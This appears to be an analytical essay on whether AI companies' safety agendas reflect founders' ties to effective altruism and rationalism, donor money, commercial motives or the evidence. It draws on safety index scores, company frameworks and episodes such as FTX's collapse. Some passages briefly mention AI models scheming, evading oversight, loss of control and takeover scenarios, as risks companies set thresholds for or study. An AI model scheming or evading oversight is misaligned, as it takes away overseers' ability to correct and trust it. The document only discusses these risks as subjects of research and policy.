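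A successful debunking argument shows that a belief came from an unreliable process. This removes a reason for accepting the belief but does not show that it is false, though people who use such arguments often want it to. As Klement points out, an unreliable process usually produces some true beliefs too, and a magic eight-ball is right about half the time. If Sacks could prove that donors' money had caused every founder's fear, we would be in the same position as if the founders had said nothing, and would still have to look at the evidence about AI.

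Yudkowsky, whose own beliefs are among those in dispute, accepts that the causes of a belief matter. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he notes that we trust the chess computer Deep Blue because we understand how its program searches for moves, even though we could never repeat the search ourselves.

### A founder's word and a founder's argument

Motives matter most when we have to take somebody's word for something. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and has to decide which to trust. She might have five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Only the arguments might let her judge the claim itself, since the other four are evidence about the people who make it.

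When Amodei says that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet, most readers can only ask what he knows and what he gains by saying so. But they can examine each of Carlsmith's six premises without knowing who paid his salary. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* makes the general point that once we have fully checked an argument, learning who made it tells us nothing more about the conclusion.

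But few people can check an argument fully. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" when an outsider cannot tell whether it is true. Anyone can multiply Carlsmith's six probabilities, but judging whether 40% is right for the third premise takes some experience of training AI systems. Outsiders who watch the debate may reasonably favour an expert who answers every objection over one who answers none, although a practised debater can look better informed than he is. Sometimes outsiders cannot see the evidence. Anthropic redacted much of the basis for METR's estimate of its speed, so readers have to trust both organisations, and the interests of both are relevant.

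People who defend the concern often rely on trust too, inferring from the worry of many well-informed researchers that there must be something to worry about. Klement thinks this reasoning can be sound, since the truth of a belief is sometimes the best explanation of why so many people hold it. Critics can respond by offering a better explanation of why they hold it, which looks like the genetic fallacy but isn't. Their research on donors is therefore a fair answer to someone who cites a list of worried experts, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's argument.

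### The same kinds of cause for everyone

We can easily explain other people's beliefs by money and friendship while treating our own as responses to the evidence. Sociologists of science once similarly blamed bias for failed theories such as phrenology and assumed that successful theories needed no such explanation. In 1976 David Bloor proposed a stricter approach, now called the strong programme. The lecture notes *Strong Programme* quote his four requirements: sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, explain both true and false beliefs, use "the same types of cause" for both (the symmetry principle), and accept that the method applies to sociology too.

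Bloor's opponents complained that his approach ignores nature, since experiments often change scientists' minds. We can avoid that problem by counting evidence as one of the causes of belief. The principle then becomes a useful check on everyone in this dispute. Someone who attributes Hinton's alarm to his conversation with Bostrom should also ask whether LeCun's years at Meta explain his calm.

The merits explanation has to be tested like the others. "Hinton changed his mind because language models improved" is a claim about Hinton's reasons, and it could be false even if AI is extremely dangerous, because people can believe true things for bad reasons.

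### An example with invented numbers

A tie to a worried network makes a warning less informative, but rarely worthless. The numbers in this example are invented to show how large the difference can be. Suppose that we start by giving a 10% probability to the claim that the risk from AI is serious. A member of the network would warn us with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it is not. After one such warning, the probability that the risk is serious is

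(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

An outsider is less easily alarmed, and would warn with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.2 if it is not. After a warning from her, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

The outsider's warning is stronger evidence because she is three times as likely to give it when the risk is serious as when it is not, while the member is only one and a half times as likely. If the member would warn with probability 0.9 in either case, his warning would leave the probability of a serious risk at 10%. A belief that is completely off-track in this way is no reason to lower the probability.

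On the same figures, reassurance from inside the network counts for more than reassurance from outside it. If a member looks into the question and does not warn us, the probability falls to about 3%, compared with about 5% if an outsider does the same. By this reasoning, Thorstad's doubts deserve extra weight because of his past ties to effective altruism.

Now suppose ten members of the network warn us. If they had each decided independently, each warning would multiply the odds by 1.5, and the probability would rise to about 86%. But if nine were repeating the first, the probability would stay at 14%.

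*Belief Dependence* describes a student cheating in a logic exam who sees one answer on Anna's paper and a different one on both Beth's and Chad's. Beth's answer seems to have more support until he remembers that Chad copied from her. Barnett argues that what matters is whether we could have predicted the agreement in advance. In another of his examples, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people tell it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should be undecided, because he has heard from only two methods. Likewise, ten people who apply Bostrom's argument correctly have given us only one argument.

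Real networks fall somewhere between copying and independence. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the ten members act as a block, with all or none of them warning, and that otherwise they decide independently. Ten warnings then give a probability of about 41%. If the chance of a block is one in two, they give about 19%. Warnings from two independent outsiders would give 50%. Even a small chance of copying therefore makes a long list of signatures much weaker evidence.

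Some philosophers think this treats followers too harshly. Barnett discusses Jennifer Lackey's objection that a person who checks a source before agreeing with it adds something of their own. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that the principle Goldman used to discount non-independent opinions holds as a general rule. Their objections have some force here, since people in the network do check one another's arguments and often disagree. Yudkowsky and Shah, for example, differ so widely about the chance of disaster that neither can simply be copying the other's estimate. Their agreement that the subject is important tells us less, because it is much easier to predict.

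### Selection, influence and common causes

In the example, we assumed how often members of the network would warn. To find the actual rate, we would have to know whether the network makes people worry or attracts people who already do. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the difficulty with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because his friend Joey inspired him, which is influence. Or they might have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, which is selection. Or their jumps might have a common cause, such as both standing on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was breaking apart and jumping was safer than staying.

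The common cause may be the danger itself. If AI was becoming dangerous, an attentive person might have joined a worried community and become worried for that same reason, and the tie would be no reason to discount the belief. But a common cause can also be unrelated to whether AI is dangerous. A childhood spent reading science fiction, for example, could lead someone both to join a transhumanist email list and to fear machines.

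Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone cannot generally separate selection from influence when some unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have forced both of them to give up running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee does too some months later. An observer might conclude that Lee had followed Pat's example, although each would have gained weight without the other. In the same way, a tie may come before a belief without having influenced it. Legg's early job with Goertzel is consistent with influence, but it is equally consistent with an earlier interest having led him to both the job and his later beliefs.

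People who know each other also tend to live through the same events. In another of Ogburn's examples, two students gain weight after fast food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym in their neighbourhood. Researchers at the AI companies also use the same models and read the same incident reports. If twenty of them become alarmed in the same week, they may be reacting to a new model rather than to each other. Their alarm would then be a response to evidence, but to the same piece of evidence, so we should not count it twenty times.

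One way to make progress is to measure what people believed before they had the tie, but this is rarely possible for founders because few wrote down their views on AI as students. The other is to look for ties that changed for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs, such as the forced sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic.

### How medical researchers measure a funder's effect

Medical researchers have more experience with this problem than anyone studying AI. Since the mid-1990s, they have published hundreds of studies of drug company funding of research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021), they often treat the funding like a medical treatment and look for its effects on the research.

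Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), the main review, combines 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on how well a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions overall. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Yet they did about as well as other studies on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so looking only for sloppy methods would not have revealed the problem.

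Charities that accept industry money may be affected too. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 drug trials in which the outcome was favourable in 85% of industry-sponsored trials and 50% of government-sponsored ones. Among trials sponsored by non-profits, the figure was 85% when industry had contributed and 62% when it hadn't.

These comparisons mix selection with influence, because a company may choose to pay for trials of drugs that really are better. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, and in one of the three that others funded.

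Oostrom's method also accounts for differences between the patients in different trials. When the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine was involved in a trial, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on a placebo. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%. The drug's advantage over the placebo was therefore 14 percentage points larger when its maker was involved. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective relative to its competitors when its maker was involved. Oostrom also found selection, with companies testing more effective drugs and choosing weaker ones to compare them with, but the 49% is what remained after she accounted for both.

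Most of the effect seems to have come from unpublished trials. The features of trial design that Oostrom could measure explained almost none of it. By her rough estimate, three unpublished trials for each one in her data would account for about 90% of it. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients.

In a comparable test of AI evaluators, several groups with different donors would publish their plans, then evaluate the same model and release all their results. Without such a test, METR's admission that it sometimes left out unflattering claims is more worrying than its list of donors, because omission was the main problem in medicine.

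The comparison with medicine is also limited because the direction of bias is harder to predict in AI. A drug company wants its drug to look good, but an investor in an AI company might want its models to look safe, so that customers buy them, or dangerous, because dangerous models sound powerful. A critic who does not say beforehand which bias to expect can treat any report as proof of bias.

### Predictions that can tell the explanations apart

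The four explanations of the companies' safety agendas share some predictions, and confirming one of those does not show which explanation is right.

Dates give only limited help in choosing between the explanations. The ideological and merits explanations can both account for founders who feared AI before they had a company. The commercial explanation predicts warnings just before a share sale or a law that would benefit the company, while the merits explanation predicts them just after a new capability or an incident. Amodei's September 2026 essay came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face and about two months before Anthropic's flotation, so its date fits both the commercial and merits explanations.

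If ideology, donors or commerce were the whole explanation, informed people with no tie, grant or financial stake would mostly be unconcerned. The concern found in the surveys of AI researchers therefore counts against all three, but it doesn't show which is closest to the truth. Critics can still say that outsiders got the idea from the network, but the more widely they say it spread, the harder it is to distinguish their account from one in which people found the argument convincing.

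Companies without ties to either movement are a better test. If the ideological or donor explanation is right, their safety agendas should largely leave out extinction. If the commercial or merits explanation is right, ties should make little difference, and what a company does should depend on its business or on how capable its models are. This comparison works only for what companies do voluntarily, since a law could require all of them to test for the same dangers.

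Changes in funding or control can help distinguish between the explanations. If a donor sells their stake and the founders stay, the donor explanation predicts a change in the safety agenda and the ideological one does not. If the believers leave and the investors stay, the predictions are reversed. Keeping an expensive commitment is strong evidence against a purely commercial motive. Dropping one is weaker evidence for a commercial motive, because a founder who is truly afraid of AI may also give in to competition.

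The table gives each explanation in its pure form.

| Explanation | Timing | Informed outsiders | Companies without ties | When money or control changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Fear follows contact with the movements. It can come before the company (shared with merits). | Little concern (shared with donor and commercial) | Little attention to extinction (shared with donor) | Founders keep the agenda even at a cost (shared with merits). It fades when believers leave. |
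| Donor | Concern grows after grants or investments arrive. | Little concern (shared with ideological and commercial) | Little attention to extinction (shared with ideological) | The agenda fades when the donors leave or other money outweighs theirs. |
| Commercial | Warnings peak before share sales, funding rounds and useful laws. | Little concern (shared with ideological and donor) | Ties make little difference (shared with merits). Attention depends on whether warnings pay. | The agenda gives way when it costs more than it earns, whoever is in charge. |
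| Merits | Concern follows new capabilities and incidents. It can come before the company (shared with ideological). | Concern that grows with the evidence | Ties make little difference (shared with commercial). Attention depends on how capable the models are. | Leaders keep the agenda even at a cost (shared with ideological). It changes when the evidence does. |

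## Whether safety agendas follow founders' ties

The three AI companies with the strongest ties to the movements also have the most developed safety agendas. Anthropic ranks first in both ties and safety grades, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The pattern mostly does not hold among the other companies.

### Ties and grades

Ranking companies by their ties is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic ranks first because it has ties of every kind, and OpenAI second because of its Open Philanthropy grant and its former directors. DeepMind's ties, mostly through Legg and its first investors, are older and weaker. xAI ranks above Meta and Microsoft because of Musk's stated beliefs. The founders of Mistral and of three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, have no known ties.

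Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The indicators cover six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety. The highest possible grade is worth 4.3 points. The table lists these scores with each company's ties, the main dangers its voluntary safety framework covers and the institute's count of the company's papers on extreme risks. The experts did not grade Microsoft, but its entry describes the framework it published in February 2025.

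| Company | Ties | Main dangers in its own framework | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strongest | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | 46 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Strong | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | 28 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Moderate | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades oversight | 40 | 2.01 |
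| xAI | Fairly weak | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; loss of control | 0 | 0.65 |
| Meta | Weak | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; loss of control | 9 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | Weak | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; AI autonomy | Not counted | Not graded |
| Z.ai | None known | No published framework | 0 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | None known | No published framework | 4 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | None known | No published framework | 0 | 0.47 |
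| Mistral | None known | No published framework | 0 | 0.33 |

For the nine graded companies, the rank correlation between ties and scores is 0.82, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Without the top three (Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind), it drops to 0.30, which could easily be chance with only six companies. Those three also build the most capable models, so the merits explanation predicts their lead just as well as the ideological one.

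The institute is not neutral. Tallinn, one of its founders, invested in both Anthropic and DeepMind, and its panel includes Russell and Krueger, who both worry about extinction. The institute also gives credit for planning against existential risk, which we would expect believers to do, so the comparison is partly circular. But the existential safety grades barely affect the ranking. Without them, only Z.ai and Alibaba change places, and they were nearly tied. The panel also did not favour the institute's donors in any simple way, since Musk was an early donor and his company received a failing grade.

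The scores also partly measure how much companies disclose, because the panel relied on public documents and a company survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral said that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. All four companies with no known ties release such models, so we cannot tell how much of their low scores comes from that choice.

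Tests of the models themselves give a less clear ranking. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Open models did worst, but one of Google's Gemini models did worse than xAI's Grok.

The grades for individual areas fit the ideological explanation less well than the overall grades do. Anthropic's lowest grade was a D+ for existential safety, where the panel found that none of the top three companies had an explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control. Its B− for current harms was the best of the nine companies. A company whose ideology put distant catastrophe first should do better on existential safety than on current harms, although a plan for controlling superintelligence is much harder to write than a privacy policy.

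### Which dangers have thresholds

Companies set capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards or a delay when reached, for much the same dangers whatever their founders believe. All six companies with frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, as well as either loss of human control or AI that speeds up its own development. Even Meta, where LeCun long dismissed the fear of extinction, added loss of control to its framework in April 2026.

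Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, they would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 at the doubled rate.

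The companies differ more in the scale of harm their frameworks cover. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures for deliberate misuse are more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Companies with stronger ties have frameworks that cover larger disasters, which is probably the best evidence in these documents for the ideological explanation. This evidence comes from only three companies, because Google and Meta give no figures. Companies also have a commercial reason to set a high threshold, since few accidents will ever reach it.

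Anthropic has no threshold for hacking in this policy, even though its Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does have one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the framework's critical level.

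A threshold matters only if the company acts when a model crosses it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, so founders' strong ties to these movements did not prevent the retreat.

### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) is the most careful count of the companies' safety papers, but it is now rather old. It covers papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched the companies' websites and a large preprint archive, and kept papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 and assigned each to the category that fitted it best.

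| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

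The topics closest to the movements' fears are power-seeking, deliberately misaligned models and the control of models that cannot be trusted, which together account for 4 of the 80 papers (5%). The largest category, which includes training on human feedback, is also the most commercially useful, because this training makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. But the category also includes methods for supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors, which would interest few people who did not expect superintelligence. A paper's category therefore doesn't reliably show why a company paid for it.

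Delaney and colleagues attributed the pattern to three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. They chose to leave out founders' values, noting that all three companies began partly as attempts to reduce large-scale risks, but it was unclear which research those values would favour. They expected work on deliberately misaligned models to grow little without outside help, because companies had weak incentives to do it. By 2026 all three companies were supplying mentors for young researchers on that topic, which is slight evidence that something besides those incentives affects what the companies study.

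The Future of Life Institute's newer count of papers covers nine companies from 2023 to May 2026 and is based on a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman kept until July 2025. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. DeepMind published the most in 2023, with 13 papers to Anthropic's 7 and OpenAI's 2, but in 2025 Anthropic published 20 and the other two 9 each. This shift is more likely due to Anthropic's growth than to a change in anyone's philosophy. The count includes only research relevant to extreme risks, so we cannot use it to judge whether companies neglect present harms.

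### xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese developers

A founder's fear of AI isn't enough to produce a strong safety agenda, as xAI shows. Musk was warning about AI nine years before he founded the company. In its framework, xAI treats loss of control as one of two main risks and promises to shut a system down in some emergencies. But the institute found no safety papers from xAI, no plan for monitoring models used inside the company and no sign of a substantial safety team. The framework also doesn't specify who decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

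This also counts against the merits explanation, since xAI trains much more powerful models than most companies and should by that reasoning take more precautions. The commercial explanation fits better, because xAI started late and was trying to catch up, and a safety team takes money and time.

A defender of the ideological explanation could reply that staff beliefs matter more than the founder's. Effective altruists have worked in safety research at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but none are known to work at xAI. This difference in staff fits the grades better than the founders' ties do. But it also weakens the claim about founders, because it implies that Musk's beliefs had little effect until he hired people who shared them. The companies might equally have hired effective altruists because they already wanted safety research, which would be selection.

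Nadella has no known ties to the movements, yet in 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that puts human control first. This suggests that a company can give priority to control without founders from the movements. However, the movements' ideas could have reached Microsoft through Suleyman, a DeepMind founder it employs, or through OpenAI, in which it has been a major investor since 2019. Commercial incentives could also explain the code, because businesses want software that stops when they tell it to. And the draft is evidence of what Microsoft says it intends, not of how much safety research it does.

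The Chinese developers have no known ties to the movements, no published frameworks and hardly any papers on extreme risks. This seems to support the ideological explanation, but Z.ai's survey answers complicate it. The company told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk and that it manages the risk of models scheming when its own staff use them. We have only its word for this, as with much that American companies say about their internal work.

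In a September 2025 national framework, China's government also called for preventing any loss of control over AI that could threaten humanity's survival. There is no sign that Californian donors or philosophers wrote this, although Chinese officials could have read Bostrom's work. The panel criticised Chinese companies for leaving the matter entirely to the government. Warnings in China therefore come mainly from officials, and a comparison of company documents misses most of them.

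### Why companies can look alike

Founders' ties could have a large effect that comparing companies would not reveal, because companies share people, copy one another and obey the same laws.

Shared staff are the clearest link between the leading companies. Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between the two. Anthropic and OpenAI also run a joint mentoring scheme at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and DeepMind runs its own there on almost identical topics. The institute found no such mentoring at the other six companies, so MATS may help explain why the top three resemble one another and the rest differ from them.

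Companies also copy one another. Anthropic (2026) claims that its first policy, from September 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, but the dates are consistent with its claim, since OpenAI published its framework that December and DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risks. Meta, Microsoft and xAI each released a first version or draft in February 2025, the month of the deadline. That timing suggests the promise influenced them more than anything their founders had read. But Mistral also signed and still has no framework, so the promise is a better explanation of when companies published than of which ones did.

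Laws have had a more visible effect. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, saying that it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes and rejects this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, which covers harmful manipulation, to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The European code of practice requires companies that sign it to always consider four risks: manipulation, hacking, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also covers hacking and manipulation in a separate compliance document. The two companies' compliance documents list nearly the same risks, so comparing only these documents would reveal hardly anything about the founders.

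*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. After that, having an auditor will no longer be a sign of a company's own priorities.

Companies also influence laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre that began inside Bostrom's institute, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. Ties at Anthropic may therefore have affected its policy, and through it the laws that affected Meta. If so, Meta resembles Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's ties.

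Suppose that ties raise a company's attention to extinction by an amount *t*, and that a company without ties copies a share *c* of the increase. The difference between the two companies is then

*t* − *ct* = (1 − *c*)*t*.

If *c* is 0.8, the comparison shows only a fifth of the real effect, so similar safety frameworks are weak evidence that founders' ties don't matter. xAI's record is better evidence, because copying cannot explain why a company whose founder worries about AI risk does less on safety than companies without such a founder.

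### What the agendas leave out

None of the voluntary frameworks has a threshold for discrimination, loss of privacy, exploitation of workers or energy use. Critics of the movements predicted this omission, but Meta's framework omits these harms as completely as Anthropic's does. Anthropic says, with some justification, that other policies and its research on social effects address these concerns, but it has not promised to hold back a model because of them.

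Some deaths also fall outside the definitions. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits claiming that their chatbots encouraged users who later killed themselves. Such deaths would not meet the law's threshold, however many there were, because each would be a separate incident. One member of the institute's panel called the companies' focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

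Concentrated power is a partial exception. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions sudden changes in the global balance of power, and its policy recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone.

The omissions may come from the way researchers divide their work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms ("pure safety"), 2,959 matched only ethics terms ("pure ethics") and 609 matched both ("mixed").

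They then examined collaborations among authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of these collaborations stay within one group, and that 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the connections between the groups. Those connections also depend on a small number of authors. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one group rose to 90.7%.

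The gap is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) had used both kinds of term, and the headline figure of 83.1% seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller give separate shares of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If the calculation ignores every collaboration involving an author who used both kinds of term, the three percentages fit together exactly. The 83.1% would then describe only how specialists choose their co-authors.

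Roytburg and Miller say that effective altruism heavily influenced safety research, but they did not test this. They also did not sort papers by employer, and they left out preprints, where companies publish much of their safety work. Their study therefore cannot link the divide between safety and bias researchers to any founder. It does suggest that, whatever a founder thinks about the far future, a company hiring safety specialists will mostly get people who have never worked with a specialist in bias.

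*AI safety for everyone* (2025), by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, reviewed mainly peer-reviewed safety research and found a great deal of work on practical problems with existing systems, such as resistance to deliberate attacks. This is good evidence against Crary's definition of AI safety as the fear of a rogue AGI. It is weaker evidence about companies, which often publish on their own websites. We also can't infer a researcher's motive from the topic, because someone afraid of extinction and someone afraid of credit card fraud might both study how to stop attackers from misleading a model.

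Even if companies concentrate on extinction, their warnings may not make the public care less about other harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments, still the best test of this, and found no such distraction. Some people read headlines about catastrophe, while others read about AI's immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Throughout, respondents worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

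These results count against the idea that founders talk about extinction because it reliably distracts the public, although a founder might try the tactic without knowing that it fails. They also measure opinions soon after people read a headline, not the effect of years of coverage. They don't show how a company sets priorities, because a manager with ten researchers has to divide them between extinction and discrimination, while a survey respondent can worry about both.

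## What happened when money, control or incentives changed

Because AI companies copy one another and share staff, comparing them hides much of any effect of their founders' ties. Another approach is to study one organisation or field before and after it gains or loses a donor, a director or a reason to make money. Social scientists call such a change a natural experiment if its cause is unrelated to the outcome they are studying. The collapse of FTX comes close, since Bankman-Fried's fraud had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. The other episodes are rougher tests, because the people whose beliefs are being studied helped choose the changes.

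### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something more ambitious. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March that OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years in general support. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

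Open Philanthropy's choice of OpenAI was not very independent. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best candidates for a partnership, largely because its technical advisers said so. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. They were Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's future brother-in-law, and Christiano, who shared a house with both men.

If Open Philanthropy's grant had created OpenAI's concern about AI safety, that concern should have grown after 2017 and faded when the grant ran out in 2020. We can't learn much from any growth, because Open Philanthropy picked a company that already agreed with it. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned", and the two organizations' main early disagreement, over OpenAI's plan to distribute AI widely, had mostly disappeared before the grant.

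The concern continued after 2020. In July 2023, when OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a four-year project on aligning superintelligence. The promise did not include computing power acquired later, so if the supply for training kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the supply in 2027. Still, if OpenAI had adopted the subject to please a donor, it would have had little reason to make such a promise three years after the donor's last payment.

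Karnofsky later defended the grant in a podcast interview, saying that it had been valuable to have a part in OpenAI's early decisions and that it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. Other supporters credit the board seat with making OpenAI pay more attention to alignment. Critics within effective altruism say the grant amounted to an endorsement, which drew effective altruists to work at OpenAI and sped up a dangerous race.

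These two groups disagree partly about quantities that nobody has measured. One defender would gladly have made the whole AI race 0.001% faster to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic guessed that a speed-up of 0.1% would outweigh the same gain. Both could be right, since the critic's speed-up is 100 times larger. Another defender thought effective altruists working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though most of them would have worked there without the grant.

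Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that several techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success, including code generation and training on human feedback, began as safety projects. This supports the critics on one point, because by strengthening OpenAI's safety work, the donor may have helped build the products it worried about.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. That week Fortune (2022) warned that the collapse could threaten important research into the dangers of AI. By The New York Times's count, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, and much of that money might have to be returned, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*.

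That total makes the field look more dependent on FTX than it was. It almost certainly includes the $500 million that Bankman-Fried paid for shares in Anthropic, money the company did not have to give back. That would leave about $30 million for the other recipients, or a little over $400,000 each on average. Losing that much could close a small research group, but it would not end a field whose total funding, by the estimates in *Gods and Demons*, had passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022. The field probably lost more in money that never arrived. Early in 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

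The field recovered and grew after this money was gone, although concern should have faded if the donor explanation were right. Open Philanthropy alone spent roughly $100 million a year on AI in 2024 and 2025, about as much as the whole field had received in 2022. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published 22 papers on extreme risks in 2023 and 38 in 2025, by the Future of Life Institute's count. The subject also became far better known. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety.

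The test is imperfect because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy. Hundreds of millions of people soon saw what language models could do, and the publicity may have more than made up for the lost grants. Concern rose as the models became more capable, including among people FTX had never funded, such as Hinton, which is roughly what the merits explanation predicts. But Moskovitz and Tuna kept giving throughout, so the episode shows only that the field could survive losing one of its two largest donors.

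FTX also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, but concern about AI spread even as people in technology dropped the label. Hao says these people kept their friendships and values, which may explain the spread in San Francisco. It hardly explains why governments with no stake in the movement took up the subject in 2023.

### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman for being "not consistently candid in his communications". He returned five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Toner and McCauley, the two directors with backgrounds in effective altruism, lost their seats. Many commentators concluded that effective altruists had tried to stop a company they thought was moving too fast.

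They could not have done it alone, because the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, and the other four all had to agree. Those four included Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and neither has a known tie to effective altruism.

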